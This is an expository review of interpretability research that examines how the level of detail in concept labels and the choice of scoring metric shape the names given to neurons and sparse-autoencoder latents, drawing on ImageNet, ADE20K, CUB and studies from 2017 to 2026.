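Dog breeds make up 12% of the classes in ImageNet-1k, while hammers and bananas have one class each. The THINGS list, whose concepts are names that people readily gave to pictures, provides a rough measure of this mix of general and specific classes. Hebart and colleagues report that 334 of the 1,000 classes also appear in THINGS and another 212 are narrower than a THINGS concept, so at least a fifth of ImageNet-1k is more specific than a name people readily gave to a picture.

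The rule against overlap is only as reliable as WordNet's links, and some classes still overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that Indian and African elephants can both be "tuskers", a separate class, and that a bathtub is also a tub.

Sometimes the pictures don't match the level of their label either. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but Kisel and colleagues found tigers and South American wildcats among the training images. In their test, OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labelled 57.2% of the images in this class as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the class still seems closer to "striped cat of any size" than to a kind of pet, so "tiger cat" would be a misleading name for a unit that matched the class perfectly.

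In ADE20K the mixing comes from the annotator. Zhou and colleagues had one annotator relabel the same 61 images after six months. On average, the names differed for 6.0% of an image's pixels; one "palm tree", for example, became a "tree". The median image had differences in only 0.3% of its pixels, so the problem affects particular objects more than the whole dataset. If half the palms were labelled "tree", a unit that detects palms perfectly would seem to fire in the wrong place half the time.

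### Agreement, cost and abstract words

People agree less about narrow categories than broad ones. Russakovsky and colleagues asked several crowd workers whether each picture showed the category in question. They say it might take five people to settle whether a cat is Burmese, but far fewer to settle whether it is a cat. Most of the remaining errors in their labels were in fine-grained classes, such as bird species. In ADE20K, where annotators could choose any word, the better of two outside annotators named 14.9% of the pixels differently from the expert.

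The same team wrote a second list for a different task, a competition in which programs had to find every object in a picture. They merged 494 of the ImageNet-1k classes into 200 mostly basic-level ones, so that all the species of birds became "bird". They wanted categories that people could easily identify, and reasoned that anyone who needed the species could add a specialised classifier afterwards.

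Outlining objects is also slow. Lin and colleagues report more than 22 hours of work per 1,000 outlines, or at least 55,000 hours for COCO's 2.5 million. They removed categories for which they would have struggled to find 5,000 examples, and narrow categories are more likely to fall short of that number. Very broad categories would easily reach it, but the team used them mainly to save time. Workers first said whether a picture contained any animals, and only then looked for dogs and cats.

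Finally, dataset makers filter out words that are hard to picture. Concreteness cutoffs remove words such as "romance", an example from Sawyer and colleagues, and would presumably also remove "deception" and every broader or narrower term for it that people can't see or touch. This is sensible for a collection of photographs, but it leaves the best-studied concept lists with almost no words for many of the things that safety researchers want to find.

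### Word lists for language models

Many word lists for text also start with concrete nouns, even though text datasets don't need pictures. Baroni and Lenci released BLESS in 2011 to test numerical representations of words. It pairs each of 200 concrete nouns with broader terms, other members of the same category, parts, attributes and typical actions.

Even a simple "is a kind of" test can mix levels. In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) tested whether the language model BERT could complete sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A hammer is a". For the students in Rosch's experiments, "bird" would be a basic-level answer and "tool" a superordinate one. A single score for such sentences doesn't show which level a model gets wrong more often.

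Other tests use a wider range of relations. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) uses facts from Wikidata, such as where a person was born, and from ConceptNet, such as that birds have feathers. The Wikidata facts are about individuals, which are more specific than any category. The test accepts only answers that are a single entry in the model's vocabulary. This tends to exclude the names of species and breeds, because rare words are much less likely than common ones to have their own entry.

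Grammatical labels also vary in granularity. The Universal Dependencies scheme, which has 17 parts of speech, labels "dogs" as a noun, while the older Penn Treebank scheme separates singular from plural nouns and labels it as a plural noun. A probe trained on the "noun" label therefore tests for a broader category than one trained on the "plural noun" label, even if both use the same sentences.

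## Do explanations change when the available labels change?

The name a neuron gets depends on the words in the concept dataset and the rule that matches neurons to those words. The standard rule for image models dates from 2017, and later methods still build on it.

### Naming a neuron by overlap

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection for image classifiers in which each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. They ran every image in the Broden dataset through the network and, for each neuron, set a threshold that its activations exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged each grid to the size of its image, marked the pixels above the threshold as active, and compared them with the pixels that annotators had marked for each concept.

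For this comparison they used intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of active pixels across the whole dataset and C is the set of pixels with a given label, then

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

The top of the fraction counts pixels that are both active and labelled, and the bottom counts pixels that are active, labelled, or both. IoU is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that score is above 0.04.

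Suppose a dataset has 200,000 pixels, and a neuron is active at 1,000 of them, responding mostly to beagles and sometimes to other dogs.

| Label | Pixels with the label | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1,000 | 600 | 600 / 1,400 = 0.43 |
| dog | 10,000 | 900 | 900 / 10,100 = 0.09 |
| animal | 30,000 | 950 | 950 / 30,050 = 0.03 |

This neuron is labeled "beagle" if the dataset has the labels "beagle," "dog" and "animal." Without "beagle," it is labeled "dog," and if "animal" is the only label available, it gets no label. "Dog" covers 90% of the neuron's active pixels and "beagle" only 60%, but "beagle" is chosen over "dog" because the neuron is inactive on most dogs.

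The fixed threshold also rules out some labels in advance. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.04 even when every active pixel has the label, because only 0.5% of pixels count as active and 0.5 divided by 12.5 is 0.04. A perfect animal detector would therefore not get the label "animal" in a dataset where animals cover more than 12.5% of the pixels. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either. For Broden these limits are only approximate, because Bau and colleagues scored each concept only on images with labels of the same kind.

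### Building a missing label from others

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed a neuron's name to be a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Their search starts with the single labels that have the highest IoU, uses AND, OR or AND NOT to add another label to each, and keeps the best results. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

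Formulas can partly make up for a missing level. "Beagle OR bloodhound" comes close to "hound", and "dog AND white" is narrower than "dog". But later studies often limit formulas to three labels, and three of ImageNet's 120 breeds would cover only 2.5% of dogs if all breeds were equally common. Someone who sees "beagle OR poodle OR boxer" may also wrongly conclude that the neuron mixes three things, when it detects dogs and the list had no "dog" label.

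In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) added broader labels using an ontology, a machine-readable description of how concepts relate. If annotators marked a region as "cat" and the ontology lists cats as animals, the region also counts as "animal". The method can then choose "animal" even though no annotator used the word. Like WordNet's links, the ontology can add only broader labels, not narrower ones.

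### The same words, applied by people and by a model

In 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model. The user supplies any list of words, and the model labels each pixel with the best-fitting word. If the user supplies several lists, such as one of species and one of body parts, the search can take labels from whichever list fits a neuron best. La Rosa and Gilpin also divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and explained each range separately, whereas Network Dissection uses only the strongest activations.

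They first checked whether the model's labels led to the same explanations as human labels. For 512 neurons in a network trained to recognise places, they computed formulas of up to three labels from the photographs in ADE20K, once with the human annotations and once with the model's. The two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels, from the weakest range to the strongest.

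In the weakest ranges, they attribute the differences to the search defaulting to labels such as "building" or "person" when none fits well. In the strongest range, where almost half the labels differed, some of the model's labels were wrong. It labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines, for example. More often the two labels were closely related, as with a neuron labeled "CD player" using the human annotations and "video player" using the model's.

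To estimate how much of this was due to granularity, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up the conflicting labels in WordNet, merged them under a shared broader category where they could find a meaningful one, and repeated this until they could merge no more. They conclude that granularity affects 12% of the concepts. They could merge a third of these using WordNet, or 4% of the total. The other 8% were pairs of labels that appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant images, such as mountain and hill, or traffic light and road. Another 17% were pairs that appeared together in more than half of the images, and 19% were pairs that did so less often or never.

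The 12% includes more than differences in category level. A traffic light isn't a kind of road, so that conflict is about where one label ends and another begins. The 4% is closer to what a taxonomy can describe, but it is probably too low because WordNet lacks some of the necessary links. It couldn't be used to unify "cushion" and "pillow", for example.

More importantly, both versions used the same list of words, so the experiment measured disagreement about where the words apply. It can't show how many neurons would get different names if the list changed. It also didn't compare two sets of human annotations. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagree about ADE20K's labels too, so some of the 44% in the strongest range might have differed even if people had made both sets.

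The scores hardly differed. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human labels and 0.079 with the model's. A researcher who saw only one set of explanations could not have told from its score that another set, with many different labels, fitted about as well.

La Rosa and Gilpin came closer to a direct test by explaining the same network with a longer, 847-class version of ADE20K's list. With human annotations, the average IoU in the strongest range rose to 0.098, while the averages for the other four ranges changed by no more than 0.001. This would make sense if neurons respond most strongly to specific things that the shorter list lacks. But the evidence is thin, because the new averages cover only 50 neurons, which vary widely, and a longer list tends to raise the best score by giving the search more labels to choose from.

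Users can also add single words to the label list. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that one neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such label, and the search had returned words like "trade name" and "brand". When they added the missing words, the search used them and the IoU rose. The search discards a suggestion that fits worse than the existing labels, so a bad guess does little harm, but a person still has to look at the pictures and think of the right word.

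### A bird model in everyday words

The effect of vocabulary is much clearer in the second experiment, on 2,048 neurons from a network trained to tell apart the bird species in CUB. One set of explanations came from a segmentation model limited to COCO's everyday categories, and another from an open-vocabulary model given lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts. For strong activations, the everyday vocabulary mostly produced "bird" or "animal" and missed the species and colours. The table gives averages for the strongest activation range and ratings from 100 people, who scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

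| Vocabulary | IoU | Active pixels that the explanation covers | Explanation's pixels that are active | Precision rating | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.029 | 67% | 3% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird-specific | 0.077 | 19% | 13% | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The everyday explanations cover most of each neuron's activity because every picture contains a bird and the neurons are usually active somewhere on it. But the neurons respond to only 3% of the area that the explanations cover. Like "animal" for the beagle neuron, "bird" is true of these neurons but too broad to help predict which birds will activate them.

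Besides vocabulary, the two methods differed in the quality of their segmentation models, and La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the bird-specific lists for this task. A fairer comparison comes from another open-vocabulary model they tried, which was trained on COCO like the everyday one and shares part of its network. With the bird-specific lists, it reached an IoU of 0.042. Changing the vocabulary therefore seems to account for roughly a quarter of the improvement from 0.029 to 0.077, and the better segmentation model for most of the rest. For the weakest activations, everyday words fitted slightly better (0.39 against 0.36), because many of those activations were on backgrounds such as water and sky.

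La Rosa and Gilpin defined a precise concept as one whose granularity matches what is in the active regions. By that standard, "bird" should have been rated clearly less precise than the names of species and colours, but the two vocabularies got almost the same precision rating. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to mark "bird" down. This fits the psychology of naming, since most people would call the same pictures "bird" themselves. The ratings differed clearly only when people judged relevance, meaning whether a concept would help to tell species apart. If non-experts are asked only whether a description is right, they may therefore approve basic-level descriptions even when the network makes finer distinctions.

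### Changing the pictures as well

Researchers tend to change the labels by switching datasets, which usually changes the pictures too. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim et al., 2023) compared explanations of the same model from different probing datasets and found that they varied greatly with the choice of dataset. The paper recommends a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data.

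When La Rosa and Gilpin explained the bird network with the human annotations of ADE20K, which mostly shows rooms and streets, the strongest activations of some neurons matched "pool table" (IoU 0.328) or "car" (0.22). CUB has neither label. A neuron's strongest activations have to fall somewhere, and on these unfamiliar pictures they fell on things that have no role in identifying birds. The score for "pool table" was more than four times the average for the bird-specific explanations, so a high IoU doesn't show that a label suits the model's task.

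Labelling a dataset at every level of detail wouldn't solve everything. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many labelled concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network relied on them. In their studies with people, explanations that used more than about 32 concepts were much less useful. Adding breeds, species and body parts to a list of labels may produce more accurate names for individual neurons but a worse explanation of the whole model.

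Explanations of a language model's neurons can also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in 2021, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites their work as one reason many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons.

### Why husky, or why dog?

A saliency map explains a single decision by highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the score for a particular category, so the map depends on which label is chosen. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) distinguishes class-level explanations, which answer "Why husky?", from group-level ones, which answer "Why dog?". The features that separate a husky from other dogs may include its blue eyes and fur pattern, while a group-level map should highlight features that dogs share.

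They also distinguish explanations of one category from contrastive ones, such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". One of their tests for contrastive maps blacks out the most highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. If the map correctly shows why the network scored husky above shih-tzu, the probability should shift from husky towards shih-tzu as the pixels disappear. A map that highlights fur texture could do well on this test without explaining why the network classified the image as a dog rather than a cat.

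Elisha and colleagues argue that most existing methods and tests consider only a single class, and that people may misread a map if they aren't told which question it answers. ImageNet-1k has no "dog" class, so the researcher also has to supply the broader category, and Elisha and colleagues used WordNet for this. Here changing the label changes the question, so two different maps of the same decision can both be correct.

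### Do most neurons have one job?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons have one main function and that few are polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things). If true, this would weaken the main argument for sparse autoencoders. To count a neuron's functions, the researchers had to decide when two responses belong to the same concept.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly, and if changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. The definition doesn't include a test of whether two concepts are distinct. A neuron that detects dogs in general, and affects what the model does with both beagles and poodles, is therefore polysemantic if the two breeds count as distinct concepts, but not if both count only as "dog".

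In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its job looks broader when weaker activations are included.

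Cammarata's standard for whether a neuron's responses are related considers how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call them unrelated. Following the neuron through training shows how one led to the other, which is better evidence that they belong together than an explanation devised afterward. But small changes can add up to a large one, so a shared history doesn't guarantee that one short label will cover everything the neuron detects.

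In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then group the times the neuron is active into "modes" with similar computational functions. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode or one that matters far more than the others. By this method, beagles and poodles count as one concept for a neuron if the network handles them in the same way. That is more principled than asking whether two texts seem alike, and closer to the level of representation than to the level of description. But researchers still have to decide how similar two functions must be to share a mode, and a stricter rule would produce more modes.

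In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by their contribution to the model's output. A neuron in these models always adds the same vector to the network's running total, multiplied by its activation. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by what activates it, but only one, promoting the word "John", if judged by its output.

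| | What they count | When responses belong together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Positive and negative sides of neurons | They form one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | They have similar functions in the network | Most have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron's contribution to the output | The neuron contributes the same or related concepts | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer |

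These results point in the same direction, but each study counts something different, so they don't confirm one another's numbers. A narrower standard would almost certainly lower Cammarata's 90%, since some of the related offshoots would count as separate functions. A broader one would raise it to about 97% by including the neurons with two related functions. Nobody has published a count of the same neurons at several levels of granularity, so the size of the drop under a narrower standard is unknown.

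Cammarata's own work on image models shows how large this effect could be. In small versions of one network, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars. The car neurons in both versions respond to one concept each if "car" counts as a single concept, but the small network's neuron responds to many if each kind of car counts separately.

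The claim that neurons rarely combine *arbitrary* things depends less on the standard. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Like the neuron for citations and Korean text that Bricken and colleagues described, it would look mixed at any reasonable level. Breadth still needs an upper limit, because everything in WordNet's noun tree is a kind of entity. Cammarata considers the exact count less important than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone asking whether networks are hopelessly tangled, but someone looking for a particular narrow concept also needs to know whether it has its own neuron or is one of many things a broader neuron covers.

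The choice of text may matter as much as the standard. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions are based on and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. A neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text could turn out to have another in these cases, but no experiment has tested this yet.

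Some evidence comes from models that send each piece of text to only a few of many "expert" subnetworks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that in two such models, the neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the text that reached them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the same text with an ordinary clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the individual word. The group also plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. If its labellers judge the same activations by both a narrow and a broad standard, the study could show how far the estimate depends on granularity.

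## Can a score tell a description that is too broad from one that is too narrow?

A unit's description can be too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or too narrow, such as "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. A score used to choose between descriptions should fall in both cases. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring metrics, largely taken from earlier studies, and found that most miss at least one of the two errors.

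They argue that most faulty descriptions fit one of these patterns, including some that don't look like mistakes about granularity. A description that mentions only cats is too narrow for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds to birds only when they are flying.

### A neuron for pets

Their main example uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron responds to pets, so it is active on the first three. The candidate descriptions are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal", and the example compares three metrics:

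- Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept.
- Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that strongly activate the neuron.
- IoU, as in Network Dissection, is overlap divided by combined extent, but here the counts are of whole pictures, not pixels.

| Description | Pictures it fits | Active pictures among them | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
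| dog | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision because every picture of a dog or cat activates it. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label.

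Papers define precision and recall differently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. Other researchers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, which swaps the two terms. One 2015 evaluation, for example, used "precision" for what is called recall here. "High precision" can therefore mean that a description is narrow enough in one paper and that it is broad enough in another.

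IoU shows that "dog" and "animal" are both worse than "pet", but not that they are wrong in opposite directions. Precision and recall together show the direction. "Dog" has perfect precision but low recall, so it is too narrow, while "animal" has perfect recall but low precision, so it is too broad.

If the right word is missing from the list, the mix of pictures can determine whether the neuron gets a name that is too narrow or too broad. Without "pet", "dog" would have a higher IoU than "animal", 0.67 to 0.5. But if the dataset had only one wild animal instead of three, "animal" would score higher, at 3/4, or 0.75.

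### Removing labels and adding them

To test the metrics more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues took units for which they had a good concept and altered the labels that mark which inputs contain it. The missing-labels test removes each label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. In both tests, a good metric should give the altered labels a lower score than the originals.

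They ran the tests on real units from image and language models, in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units. The table gives the results on real units for some of the metrics.

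| Metric | What it measures | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether activation and concept rise and fall together | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the list of activations and the list of labels | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | Precision, averaged over different levels of recall | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
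| IoU | As defined above | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | As defined above | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC | How often active inputs rank above inactive ones for the concept | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample rich in strong activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | As defined above | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept, minus the average without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
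| Accuracy | How often label and activation agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The first five metrics passed, two gave inconclusive results, and the remaining eleven failed at least one test. F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1). For a simulated unit, both tests lower IoU from 1 to 0.5, so a reader can't tell from IoU alone whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

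Recall's failure also affects a common kind of human study, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits them. Nobody has to label the other inputs, but the method measures only recall, so a description that is too broad can still score well. "Animal", for example, fits every picture of a dog. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric passing both tests. La Rosa and Gilpin's volunteers barely marked "bird" down, which shows how easily people accept a broad word.

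### Why rare units are harder to score

Recall and precision fail no matter how often a unit is active, while most of the other metrics fail only when activations are rare. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts out of a million, and its description fits those texts plus another 1,000 on which the latent is inactive. Half of the texts that the description fits are wrong, so precision and IoU are both 0.5. But ordinary accuracy is 99.9%, because the description is right about the 998,000 texts that it doesn't fit. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results for active and inactive texts to prevent this problem, is even higher, at 99.95%, and AUC has the same weakness.

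A description that is too narrow can also score almost as well as a perfect one. If it fits only 500 of the 1,000 active texts and no inactive texts, the other 500 active texts are among the 999,500 that lack the concept. If each activation counts as 1, the average activation without the concept is only 0.0005. The mean activation difference is therefore 0.9995, compared with 1 for a perfect description.

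This is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders, whose latents are rarely active. In simulation, nearly all the metrics other than recall and precision passed both tests when units were active on a tenth of the inputs.

### Samples that favour one level

Checking a description against a million texts is impractical, so many researchers use top-and-random sampling, in which half the inputs strongly activate the unit and the other half are random. Bricken and colleagues scored their latents this way. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs of each kind, correlation favoured broad descriptions, even though it had passed both tests on the full data.

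In the example above, the description wrongly fits about one text in a thousand. Only about one in 40 random samples of 25 texts will include such a text, and in the others the description looks perfect. In a simulation with a unit this rare, doubling the labels lowered the score in only 2.7% of trials. Researchers can correct for the bias by giving the random inputs more weight, but a small sample may still contain no mistakes.

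Testing a unit on newly generated inputs has the opposite bias, favouring descriptions that are too narrow. A researcher has a model generate pictures or texts from the description, then checks whether they activate the unit. If the unit responds to all dogs and the description is "beagle", every generated beagle will activate it and the description will look perfect. The comparison inputs usually come from an ordinary dataset that nobody has labelled for the concept. Some may show beagles without being labelled as beagles, so researchers have tended to choose metrics that missing labels don't affect, and those metrics also favour narrow descriptions.

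The two biases can offset each other. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining them into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023.

### Real categories instead of random ones

Random labels only crudely imitate a description at the wrong category level. A description that is too broad for beagles is more likely to cover other hounds than random classes such as cars and mushrooms. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an ImageNet classifier, replacing each class with the smallest WordNet category above it.

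| Metric | Score fell with random extra labels | Score fell with the real broader category |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 65% |
| AUC | 17% | 52% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 47% | 70% |
| IoU | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 100% | 99.6% |

The same metrics pass in both sets of results, which they call "essentially identical", but AUC, balanced accuracy and top-and-random sampling failed much less badly with real categories. One likely reason is that the next WordNet category up often contains far more than twice as many pictures as the class, which makes the error easier to detect. Recall did no better because a broader category cannot lower it.

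The missing-labels test used neurons for broader categories and replaced each category with its largest subcategory. All five metrics that had passed still passed, though IoU did so narrowly, at 92%.

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor, so they also compared how well the metrics picked out the right concept for neurons whose function they knew. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect metric scores 1, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall averaged 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Most of these neurons were in the final layer, where each corresponds to a class, and neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

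Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a constant shift in activations. When they added 1 to every activation, which makes no practical difference to a network that can adjust for it in the next layer, cosine similarity's performance on this comparison fell almost to zero. It began to match neurons with concepts that are nearly always present. They recommend correlation instead because it subtracts the average first, which removes the shift.

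### How a language model writes a description

Automated descriptions add another source of error, because a language model also has to generate the wording. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that many later studies have adapted. They ran a model on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave another language model 40 short extracts, with the activating tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed, and asked for a concise description of what the extracts had in common. At the time, describing a million latents this way would have cost about $200.

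The choice of extracts affects how broad the description is. Extracts with the strongest activations tend to produce narrow descriptions. For one latent, they led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, as in physical barriers and chemistry. Extracts from the latent's whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. When the descriptions were used to identify texts that activate the latent, the answers were right 93% of the time with the broader one and 74% with the narrower one.

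Sampling the whole range can also make a description worse. Another latent activated most strongly on text about food, leftovers and eating, and a description based on those extracts was right 89% of the time. With extracts from the whole range, the language model wrote a vague description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The weaker activations apparently obscured the pattern, so the model wrote something general enough to fit everything.

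The instructions also affect how broad a description is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts the model to be "specific and concise" and to look for a pattern common to all the examples. These instructions can conflict, because one odd example may force the model to use a broader word. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, and prompts it for the most specific property found only in the first group. The inactive documents help only if a broader description would fit some of them, so ten documents about tax law wouldn't show that a description should be "beagles" rather than "dogs".

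### How another model scores it

The older method of scoring a description is simulation. A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent will activate on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers have usually combined it with top-and-random sampling, which favours broad descriptions.

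Paulo and colleagues proposed several scoring methods that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model uses the description to predict which of several texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. They tested their descriptions on 100 activating texts, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 non-activating ones. Descriptions written from the strongest examples did worse on weaker activations, which a test on strong activations alone would have missed.

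With random non-activating texts, this test still penalizes descriptions that are too narrow much more than ones that are too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to beagles, its description is "dogs", and other dogs appear in one text in a thousand. The 100 random texts will contain an average of 0.1 texts about other dogs, so accuracy will be about 99.95%. Now suppose the latent responds to all dogs, its description is "beagles", and half of the 100 activating texts are about beagles. The scoring model will miss the other 50, and its accuracy will be 75%.

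EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo worked on these methods, gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but random texts are unlikely to contain the word, so they are unlikely to expose the error. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that most of their latents were active in less than 0.1% of the data. As latents become rarer and more specific, random texts become less useful for checking them.

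Fuzzing can miss a different kind of excess breadth. One latent responded mainly to "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". It was described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but the description was too vague about the surrounding text to pick out the sentences. Comparing the two scores can therefore help show whether a description is too broad about the word or about its context.

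### Harder counterexamples

A score can better detect overly broad descriptions if the test includes texts that fit the description but don't activate the latent. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that automated descriptions tend to be too broad, and that these similar sentences revealed this more effectively than random texts. This suggests that random texts are too lenient on broad descriptions in practice, even though the strongest activating examples can make descriptions too narrow.

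Researchers have only partly adopted the remedy. In November 2026, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested each description on 20 activating texts, 10 with no activation and 10 near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used random inactive texts and, separately, up to 50 texts on which the latent was inactive but a similar latent was active. In the same month, *DECODE* (2026) used random non-activating texts, although it points out that activating examples alone can't show whether a description is specific enough. Scores from these studies aren't comparable, because the same description can do well in one test and badly in another. The wider problem is described in the subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance".

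Another approach is to ask a language model to judge breadth. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the model activating examples and has it rate each description's specificity from 1 to 5, with 3 for a useful but fairly broad description and 1 for one too broad to use. This discourages empty descriptions such as "things" or "important words", but it can also penalise an accurate one. If a latent responds to all plural nouns, "plural nouns" is the right description, however broad it sounds, but activating examples alone can't show whether the latent does respond to all of them.

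Generated text can expose a description that is too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested texts generated from that description, and they didn't activate the latent. The paper's new method produced a description that named the programming language Dart and some of its software components, and texts generated from it activated the latent strongly. "Web development" was clearly a poor description, but the test can't show that "Dart" has the right breadth, because generated text favours narrow descriptions. If the latent also responded to a related language, the texts about Dart would have scored just as well.

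### One description for many latents

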